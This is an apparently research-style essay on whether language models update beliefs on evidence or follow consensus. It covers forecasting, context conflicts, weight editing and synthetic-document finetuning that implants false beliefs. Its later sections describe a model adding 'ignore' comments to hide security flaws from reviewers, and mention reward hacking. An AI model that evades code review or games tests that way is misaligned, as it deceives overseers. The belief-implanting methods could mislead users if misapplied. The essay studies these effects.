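A simple control is to reverse the observation, so that in the prompt brighter light does produce faster electrons. The wave theory explains this well, and a model that reasons from the evidence should keep that theory. A model that proposes packets of light in both cases is responding to the form of the question or to a leak. This control applies Nozick's condition, since it tests whether the answer would change if the facts did.

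Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in five versions, with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, its makers say they aim to reconstruct what people believed at the time and forecast elections, among other things. The series could also be tested on scientific questions. If evidence for continental drift was accumulating in print, a model that tracked the evidence should assign drift a slightly higher probability at each cutoff, even while most geologists still rejected it, whereas a model that tracked opinion should not. Small models are good enough for such comparisons because the researcher only needs to see whether a probability rises or falls.

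They are not good enough for the Einstein test. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. On the assumption that each model went through its corpus once, this gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation compared with talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | 40 billion | 0.04 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 0.09 |
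| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 0.12 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 16 |

GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but got sums of five-digit numbers right only about 9% of the time. Nobody would expect it to find the equations of general relativity, and today's vintage models are much weaker. Their failures are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model trained on old text could find them in principle.

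In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a successor at about the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. Historical text alone may not support a much more capable model, because current leading models have trained on far more text than survives from before 1931. To match those models, a vintage model would need another source of skill that does not reveal later discoveries, such as practice at mathematics.

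### Present models and results that nobody had published

The other way to get past the cutoff is to test modern models on results too recent for their training data. In 2024, the neuroscientists Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues did this with a test called BrainBench. They took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with different but plausible results. Models and human experts had to pick the real one. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The models chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the 171 human experts and 50% expected from guessing.

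This is good evidence that a model can predict results it has not seen. But most journal results are roughly what the field expected, so a model that had learned those expectations perfectly would do well. The same group later trained a very small model (124 million parameters) on neuroscience papers alone, and it also matched the experts. This suggests much of the task depends on patterns in how such papers usually turn out. To test whether models can predict departures from consensus, we would have to look only at the papers whose results surprised the experts and measure how often the models assigned the true version a higher probability.

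Benrimoh and colleagues mention a microbiology case in which an AI system, given only introductory information, proposed a hypothesis that matched findings a laboratory had not yet published. They regard the case as a proof of concept for their test. But the laboratory had published closely related work in 2023, so some of the steps leading to the hypothesis were already in print.

An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* (roughly, "Will AI achieve a breakthrough in physics?"). Sometimes the model's answer differed from the one the experts had prepared, and when the researchers rechecked their work, they found small errors in some of their own solutions. The model's correct disagreement with experts in those cases is relevant to whether it tracks truth or consensus. But these were calculation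 mistakes, and the experts agreed as soon as they checked. A mistaken theory that everyone has used for decades is much harder to correct.

IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra to identify who made an unsigned 1808 sketchbook owned by Yale. The model named a French aristocrat and found a travel journal of his, and Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey. Claude Fable 5.2 suggested the same man without finding the journal. The handwriting check did not depend on any model's training data. But the answer contradicted no established opinion, so the case shows that a model can draw inferences from scattered evidence without testing whether it can resist a consensus.

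The most ambitious recent claim, and the hardest to assess, comes from an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published in November 2026, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, the theory gives finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, reproduces the formula for the entropy of black holes, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. One physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and another, Peter Woit, called it a publicity stunt. A good theory needs all three results because they agree with what physicists already accept, but a wrong theory could produce them too. Telling the two apart will require a new prediction and an experiment, which could take a very long time in quantum gravity.

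### Whether a forecast adds anything to the crowd's

Forecasts of ordinary events can be scored much sooner. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability someone gave to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks models and people questions before anyone knows the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It calculated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the combined forecasts of AI systems in each quarter from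 mid-2024 to mid-2025. The models in both comparisons are old by now, so neither comparison is a good guide to current models.

A model can also score well by copying the crowd. Some models in ForecastBench receive the crowd's current forecast in the prompt, and a model that repeated it would get the same score as the crowd. A model that isn't given the forecast may still find articles that quote betting odds if it has a search tool. We therefore want to know whether combining the model's forecast with the crowd's gives a better forecast than the crowd's alone.

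Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_m$ be the typical size of the crowd's and the model's errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors. If neither is biased, the best average of the two gives the model a weight of

$$w=\frac{\sigma_c^2-\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_m}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2-2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_m}$$

Suppose the crowd's errors are typically 0.30, for a Brier score of 0.090, and the model's are 0.33, for a score of 0.109. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the best weighted average gives the model a weight of 27% and scores 0.087, so including the model improves the forecast even though it is less accurate than the crowd. If the model had instead copied the crowd and added random noise, the correlation would be 0.30/0.33, or 0.91, and the model's best weight would be zero.

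BrainBench suggests that models may complement human experts more than they complement one another. The correlation in which items were hard was about 0.75 between models, but only about 0.15 between models and human experts.

Another check, which needs no algebra, is to count how often events happened when the crowd gave them about a 40% chance and the model about 70%. If they happened 40% of the time, the model's disagreement carried no information, and if they happened 55% of the time, both forecasts carried some. On most such questions the crowd is unsure, whereas in a mistaken consensus it is nearly certain, so the closest parallel is a set of questions to which the crowd gives perhaps 2% and the model 10%. Among 100 of these, about two events should happen if the crowd is right, and about ten if the model is.

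## Revising a belief when the prompt contains new evidence

The training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff contains none of the later evidence for continental drift, but we can put that evidence in the prompt and see whether the model changes its answer, and by how much.

### How far a belief should move

A model should revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the prompt contains evidence that is 20 times likelier if the claim is false. The odds fall to 9 to 20, and the probability to 9/29, or about 31%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower it to about 2%. If the second report is copied from the first, the probability should stay at 31%. It should also stay there if a user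 only repeats that the model is wrong, provided people do that about as often when they are mistaken as when they are right.

The starting probability should depend on whether the new evidence is of a change in the world or of an earlier mistake. After a country elects a new president, older documents are still right about their own time, and the model should still name the earlier president when asked about an earlier year. Because elections happen on a schedule, some of the office-holders in a model's training data have probably been replaced two years after its cutoff, so the starting probability of such a change should be fairly high. If a journal withdraws a finding, the documents that relied on it were wrong from the start, and the model should reconsider whatever it inferred from them. Journals rarely withdraw findings, so the starting probability should be lower in this case.

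Models don't seem to allow for the possibility that a fact has changed since training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages in the prompt were least persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Passages about facts that change should be more persuasive than others, because what the model learned in training may be out of date.

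### When the prompt contradicts the training data

To create a conflict, researchers first ask a model a question without a document to see what it learned in training, then ask again with a document that gives a different answer. Early results depended heavily on how researchers made the document. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), in 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in existing passages, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In 2023, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer, and models followed the prompt 96% of the time. After a name swap, the rest of the passage may still fit the original answer, which gives a careful reader reason to doubt the new one.

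If every document in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring all of them. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also included correct documents on questions the model had got wrong. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places.

| | Claude Opus | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the document when only the document was right | 90.1% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
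| Followed the document when only the model's own answer was right | 31.3% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

*ClashEval* found that Claude Opus was 2.9 times as likely to follow a correct document as a false one, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 were only 1.5 times as likely. These ratios may overstate how well the models judged the documents, because the correct documents concerned questions that the model had got wrong. The model was probably less confident on those questions, and *ClashEval* also found that models follow documents more often when they are less confident.

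The models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, whereas the reference work gave 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 30 mg and a false one that gave 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when a document gave 300 mg. This tendency helps a model reject misprints, but it would also lead a model to reject a correction to a mistaken consensus if the true answer were far from its own.

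Later models are still easy to mislead with plausible text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from what it had learned in training. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible passage that contradicted the right answer. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models follow a passage less often when it is less plausible.

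Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer, without being told that the answer was wrong. The tested models usually gave the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude did so less often than the others. All five did much better on FaithEval, an older test whose documents contradict common sense.

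Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document conflicts with what the model had learned. A model might reasonably treat such a prompt as a reading exercise and report what the document claims, but it could still mention the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned it more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so they sometimes detected the conflict but left it out of the answer.

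### Withdrawing a conclusion

A new premise can undercut an argument without directly denying its conclusion. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tests how language models handle such premises, using the Belief-R problems, which are modelled on a psychology experiment. In one problem, the model reads "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to finish." It should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then reads "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library." Most people now answer that she may or may not, because the library could be closed. When the added premise is instead "If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library," most people keep the original conclusion.

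Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and averaged each model's accuracy on problems where new evidence should change the answer and problems where it should not. The best model scored about 50%. A model that never changed its answer would also score 50%, as would one that always switched to "may or may not". Telling the models to reason step by step hardly helped.

The answer key is open to question, though. The problems are about what must follow if the premises are true, and in strict logic the first two premises still guarantee that she will study late. The correct answers came from human annotators, and the researchers kept only problems on which at least four out of five agreed. Some models may have lost marks for applying textbook logic where the annotators used common sense. Because the key reflects majority opinion, it is also an awkward standard for testing whether models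 merely follow majorities.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids both difficulties by using invented words and calculating the right answer from stated rules. For example, a model might read that a Kitylu normally has some property and later that one particular Kitylu is an exception. In problems of this type, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when an update supported its current answer, but only 3.5% of the time when an update defeated it. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a model that just repeated its last answer would produce the same pattern.

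Some models identified evidence against their answer but did not change it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of defeating updates as weakening the claim but gave the right new answer after only 20% of them.

Without extra reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting updates than on defeating ones. Extra reasoning reduced that gap to less than one point. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap was 67 points. Its gap almost disappeared on another type of problem, about properties that members of a category inherit. The study tested only these two reasoning configurations, so its results don't show how the latest reasoning models behave. *DeltaLogic* (2026) reports that small models which reason well from fixed premises often fail after a minimal change to one premise.

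### Testing updates against Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models of up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, they recorded the probabilities that a model gave to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers." They also recorded the probability that the model gave to that remark when the prompt named each author as the favourite. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of these last two probabilities determines how much the remark should shift the odds between the authors.

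The correlation between the models' actual updates and those that Bayes' rule required rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest to 0.74 in the largest. Every model updated too little, typically less than half as much as its own probabilities implied. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were. Their test checks only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, so a model with false beliefs about Jane Austen, for example, could pass. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a similar measure in games and found that updates became less consistent with Bayes' rule as play went on.

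*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, built from the results of real experiments. It covers 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the model reads up to 16 related results and states a probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a further experiment, which the model doesn't see, rather than from expert opinion.

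Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the supported one higher about 75% of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than those of a forecaster who always said 50%, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low.

The models usually changed their probabilities in the right direction but by too much. The worst was Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning. Its updates were about eight times too large in log-odds, so if it went from 50% to 91% after reading a result, the outcomes justified going to only about 57%. Igoe and colleagues also trained their own version of Qwen3 on problems of this kind, and its updates were close to the right size. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities were still about the right size, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Training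 can apparently teach a model how cautious to be without teaching it which evidence matters in a new field.

These findings are compatible with Imran and colleagues' report that updates were too small. Imran and colleagues compared a base model's updates with its own probabilities, whereas Igoe and colleagues compared a model's stated percentages with later experimental results.

Nobody has an answer key for the questions on which today's consensus may be wrong. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test that needs none. If $p_0$ is a model's probability before it considers the evidence and $p_1$ its probability afterwards, a Bayesian's expected change is zero:

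$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_1-p_0\mid p_0\,]=0$$

If we could predict that the evidence would raise our confidence, we should have raised it already. A model whose confidence usually rises from 80% and falls from 20% after new evidence is therefore entrenching its existing views. Testing for these predictable shifts would not catch a model that never revised its confidence.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model can fail in opposite ways, by keeping its answer against good evidence and by giving it up on poor evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a town and recorded its confidence. A second prompt then told Gemma what another model had answered and how often that model was right. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could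 set both its answer and its accuracy. In half the trials, this prompt also showed Gemma its own first answer.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although that answer contained no new information about the town.

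Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. On a question with two options, someone who is 80% sure should not switch because of an adviser who is right 70% of the time. With its first answer hidden, Gemma often did:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if less confident than | Gemma usually switched if less confident than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
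| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect. Overall, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it by roughly the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues also found both tendencies in GPT-4o.

In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answers are in the prompt, which should make it less likely to change them. But the user can keep objecting, and training on human approval may reward the model for agreeing. Changing an answer after an objection can be right, because a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) proposes asking the model how likely each piece of information would be if the claim were true or false, calculating how probable the claim should then be, and comparing this with the probability the model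 gives.

False arguments can mislead a model more than bare contradiction does. Luo, Rath and colleagues gave models realistic tasks, such as drafting a health leaflet from a supplied document, and found that the models almost always flagged the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which the success of false medical claims depended on whether the prompt presented them as an official guideline or as someone's own claim. Official guidelines deserve more trust, but anyone writing a prompt can label a false claim as an official guideline.

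### Recent news, reversed advice and retracted papers

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an argument with Gemini 3, whose training data ended before 2025. The model denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it replied that he had faked them. It accepted the date only after he turned on its search tool so it could look up the evidence itself.

Gemini was right to treat the search results as better evidence, since a user can fake an article more easily than a page the model finds itself. But it started with too low a probability that the year was 2025. Suppose the articles were five times as likely to appear if the year was 2025 as if it wasn't. A model that started at 1% would reach only 5%, and its continued doubt would follow correctly from Bayes' rule. Because people use models for months or years after the training cutoff, Gemini should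 have started with a high probability that its training data was out of date. If it had started at 90%, the same articles would have raised the probability to 98%.

In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from children at high risk of allergies until age three. It withdrew this advice in 2008, and in 2015 a trial of 640 high-risk infants showed that avoiding peanuts increased the risk of peanut allergy. By age five, 17.2% of the children who avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them regularly. A model trained only on text from before 2008 should change its answer about avoiding peanuts when the prompt includes this trial. Current models can't be tested this way because their training data contains the new advice as well as the old.

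A retraction should return a model to the belief it held before the study, since it removes evidence without providing evidence for the opposite view. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19 that reported a higher death rate among those given hydroxychloroquine. The journal retracted it two weeks later, after the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers check it. Suppose a model had given a 50% probability to the drug being harmful, and the study had raised that to 90%. The retraction should bring it back to 50%. A drop to 10% would mean the model had treated the retraction as evidence that the drug was safe.

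### What retrieval can and cannot fix

In *ClashEval*, models whose own answer was wrong mostly adopted the right one when given a correct document. One up-to-date page should therefore usually be enough to correct a model's outdated answer about an office-holder or sports record.

Retrieval helps less when few pages have taken up a correction. If a search returns a copy of a retracted paper saved before the retraction, the copy won't mention that the paper was retracted. And after the peanut trial, a search could have returned nine pages that repeated the old advice and one that reported the trial. Suppose each page of old advice, taken alone, is three times as likely if the advice is right as if it is wrong, while the trial result is 50 times as likely if the advice is wrong. A model that began undecided and treated the nine pages as independent would multiply nine threes together, divide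 by 50, and get odds of nearly 400 to 1 that the old advice was right. But if all nine pages copied the Academy's recommendation of 2000, the model should count them only once. The odds would then be 3 to 50, which gives the old advice a probability of about 6%.

The old pages may also have been in the training corpus. If so, they have already influenced the model's confidence, and their appearance in the prompt should not raise it further.

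Experiments suggest that the number of documents affects what models answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which models that received 50 to 100 passages gave their trained answer less than 3.6% of the time, which is helpful if the passages are correct. In *ClashEval*, by contrast, adding four related documents to the original one made GPT-4o and Claude Opus follow false documents less often, but it also lowered their overall accuracy. Those four were chosen for their similarity to the question, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they all repeated an outdated view.

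### Accepting a claim and judging the evidence for it

A model that accepts whatever its prompt states gives the right answer exactly when the prompt is right, so its accuracy depends entirely on whoever chose the documents. It does not track the truth by Nozick's first condition, because it would have believed the same statement even if the statement had been false.

To test whether a model judges evidence, researchers should keep the claim the same and vary the evidence for it. One prompt could report that feeding infants peanuts prevented allergies in a randomised trial with 640 children, and another that it did so in three children a doctor knew. A model that merely accepts statements would respond identically to both, while one that judges evidence should revise its belief much more after reading about the trial.

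A test of whether models respond to evidence must vary the substance of that evidence as well as its style. Luo, Rath and colleagues presented the same false claims as social-media posts, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to carry out the task as the format became more formal, possibly because the longer documents gave it more false details to notice. The other models changed little. These results show some sensitivity to presentation, but they can't show whether the models would have recognised good evidence, because every version argued for a wrong answer.

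Igoe and colleagues' biology test comes closer, because some of the results are much more relevant to the hypothesis than others. On the drug data, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of gene activity than to specific measurements. The models did learn something from the evidence, since their confidence in the correct answer rose as they read more of it. But few people have an opinion about one gene in one line of cancer cells, so the models had no consensus to resist. A test of whether models can resist consensus would use equally good experiments on a claim made repeatedly in the training corpus, and would include some cases where the experiments support the claim.

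## Changing a belief through further training

A document in the prompt affects only that conversation because it doesn't change the model's parameters. To change what a model believes in every conversation, developers have to change the parameters, either by editing them directly or by training the model on new text.

### What follows if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome

Training a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" is easier than getting it to believe that the tower is there.

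| What should happen | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model draws new conclusions | The tower is in Italy, and a tourist from Berlin who wants to see it should fly to Rome |
| It withdraws old ones | The tower is the tallest structure in Paris, and one can walk there from the Louvre |
| It leaves other facts alone | The tower is iron, the Louvre is in Paris, and local time at the tower is Central European Time |
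| Unclear | Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the Paris World's Fair of 1889 |

The last row depends on how the tower came to be in Rome. If someone took it apart and moved it last year, its history stays the same. If it has always stood there, much of what the model learned about the fair is wrong too.

Withdrawing conclusions that relied on the old belief is probably the hardest part. A model trained on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has to infer from that sentence alone that the tower is no longer the tallest structure in Paris.

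### Editing the weights directly

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the activations for the subject's name until the model could no longer give the correct answer, then restored the activations one at a time to see which ones brought it back. The activations with the most effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

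ROME treats a matrix *W* in one of those layers as a lookup table. The matrix turns a key *k*, the pattern of activations for "Eiffel Tower", into a value *v* that carries information about the tower. An optimiser searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", and ROME then changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying this by the tower's key $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix *C* summarises the keys of ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other facts small.

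The formula also suggests why such an edit is shallow. It takes effect when the model processes the words "Eiffel Tower", and a question about the tallest structure in Paris doesn't contain them.

Two benchmarks confirmed in 2023 that edited models often miss what follows from a new fact. Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about the consequences of each. For example, changing who someone's mother is may also change who their siblings are. The editing methods of the time often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, used questions that take several steps, such as who is mayor of the city where a particular tower stands. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact but failed badly when they had to combine it with another.

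Later methods had similar problems. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a leading editing method in 2025, on false stories several paragraphs long, which they broke into single-sentence edits. The edited models often picked up one piece of a story without forming a coherent belief, and adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help. This was a difficult test because AlphaEdit was designed for simple links, like the one between a landmark and its city, but most scientific beliefs are more like the stories.

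### Which revision is the right one

These tests assume that we know what a model should believe after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Peter Hase and colleagues, argues that we often don't. Researchers had treated editing as a case of belief revision, a long-standing problem in philosophy, and expected a model's answers to stay logically consistent after an update. But consistency doesn't always determine which beliefs should change. The tower can't be in Rome if it stands on the Champ de Mars and the Champ de Mars is in Paris. Someone who accepts that the tower is in Rome can restore consistency by giving up either of the other two claims. There is no agreed way to count beliefs, so a rule that the model should change as few as possible doesn't settle the choice either.

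Some edits have consequences that nobody has worked out. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and they note that it is unclear whether a year would still be the same length. That depends on the strength of the force: if the sun pulled on the earth exactly as hard as it does now, a circular orbit at the earth's distance would still take a year. But a planet's orbital period would grow with the square of its distance from the sun, so Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far out as the earth, would take 27 years instead of 12. The orbits would also be unstable. A model that fully accepted the cubic law would have to reject many astronomical observations or invent explanations for them.

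*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* lists twelve open problems, some of which concern the benchmarks. Earlier work used claims as vague as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", and it is hard to say what follows from a claim whose meaning is unclear. Other problems concern whether models have beliefs to edit at all. The paper proposes a partly artificial test in which researchers can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would believe after each edit.

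The critique is right about hard cases like gravity, but it doesn't excuse the failures on MQuAKE, because a tower in Rome is in Italy under any interpretation.

### Training on documents that take a claim for granted

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, took a different approach. They left the parameters to ordinary next-token training and changed the text:

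1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and drew a list of key facts from it. This settles many of the questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open.
2. For each key fact, a language model suggested kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each kind.
3. The language model wrote the documents and revised them to agree with the description.
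4. The researchers trained the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were part of its original corpus.

To check that training on synthetic documents resembles ordinary learning, they also trained models on real articles about true events from after the cutoff. Models learned about these events roughly as well from synthetic documents as from the same amount of real text.

Wang and colleagues implanted twelve false claims, mostly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the strictest of their four main tests, they showed the model descriptions of both the true and the false version and asked which was more likely. Belief in the false version fell as the claims became less plausible. A model can also act on a claim that it would reject on reflection. The model trained on the cubic law used it to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both laws side by side. In another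 case, a model was trained to believe that human reviewers skip any code marked "ignore". When instructed to hide security flaws in code, it sometimes added "ignore" comments, but it rejected the claim when asked to consider it.

### Measuring how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues extended this work to 24 false claims, implanting most of them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the model used a claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim under pressure, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

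One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied this claim, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents usually answered in line with their implanted claims, except for the most absurd ones. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions about consequences.

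The models also kept these beliefs through considerable argument. When the researchers told them that recent training had taught them something false and that they should answer from first principles, their belief fell only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions in four-turn debates, the trained models often tried to persuade it of the false claim, whereas a model that had only received the claim in its prompt often gave it up.

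Extra reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. It switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, and on the more plausible claims it tended to switch from the truth to the falsehood. In one run, its reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. A limit of 1,200 tokens is low by current standards, and Qwen's reasoning was mostly repetitive beyond that length, so the result may not hold for newer models with better training in reasoning.

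How well the claims took hold depended on their plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up, and looked like a true belief even to the strictest probes |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Held up; the strictest probes could not detect three of five |
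| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up, but the strictest probes could detect such claims |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and probes could detect it |

For the strictest probes, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They fitted each probe to 59 of the 60 topics, including the other implanted claims with their correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. This test is harder for an implanted falsehood to pass than an ordinary truth probe, because the probe can learn any feature that reveals implanted falsehoods. That feature need not be disbelief, since the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" unusually often and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

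### Where implanted beliefs stay shallow

A model should extend a new belief to whatever follows from it and leave everything else alone. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tested both. A model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update related ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on partisan conversations affected their answers less as questions moved further from the training topics.

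The amount of text supporting a claim also matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to adopt whatever facts appear in a special section of its prompt. The training used 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. The model's beliefs were firmer than those from an ordinary prompt, but they gave way more easily in long arguments than those of 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

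A model may accept a claim without its character changing in the way the claim would suggest. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and training that rewards it can make a model misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent this with about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws, but the documents did not protect the model.

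*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your model*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' work, identifies measurement as the main difficulty. It describes models as having many separate belief-like tendencies rather than beliefs that a single test could establish. The cubic-gravity model fits this description. Wang and colleagues suggest a harder test, which is whether a model can be trained to tell its implanted beliefs from its true ones. Earlier methods for removing knowledge often left the original facts in the parameters, where a little further training could bring them back, so a model may assert a new claim without having lost the old one.

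### A false consensus made in the laboratory

The 40,000 documents are a small artificial consensus, since they agree with one another and cover a false claim from many angles. Their success in installing a false belief supports the argument that a model is wrong when its corpus is wrong. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked about such a document, the model easily recognised that it was untrustworthy, but training on the documents still installed every kind of claim except the obvious falsehoods about as well as before. Replacing famous people and institutions in the documents with invented ones also had no clear effect, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models do weight sources.

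But text that comes late and all at once affects the model far more than its share of the training data, so the model was not counting assertions across its whole training history. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens, while Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, or 750,000 times as many. The original corpus must have included a huge number of recipes that give 350°F. The new documents override them because the loss during further training covers only the text in that stage, so forgetting the old recipes barely raises it.

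Frequency could explain much of the resistance to absurd claims, even though a model seems to reject them because they clash with the rest of its knowledge. Countless documents state the inverse-square law, few mention Dustin Johnson's decision, and none in the training data describe events after the cutoff. A model that only weighed direct assertions would therefore show a similar order of difficulty.

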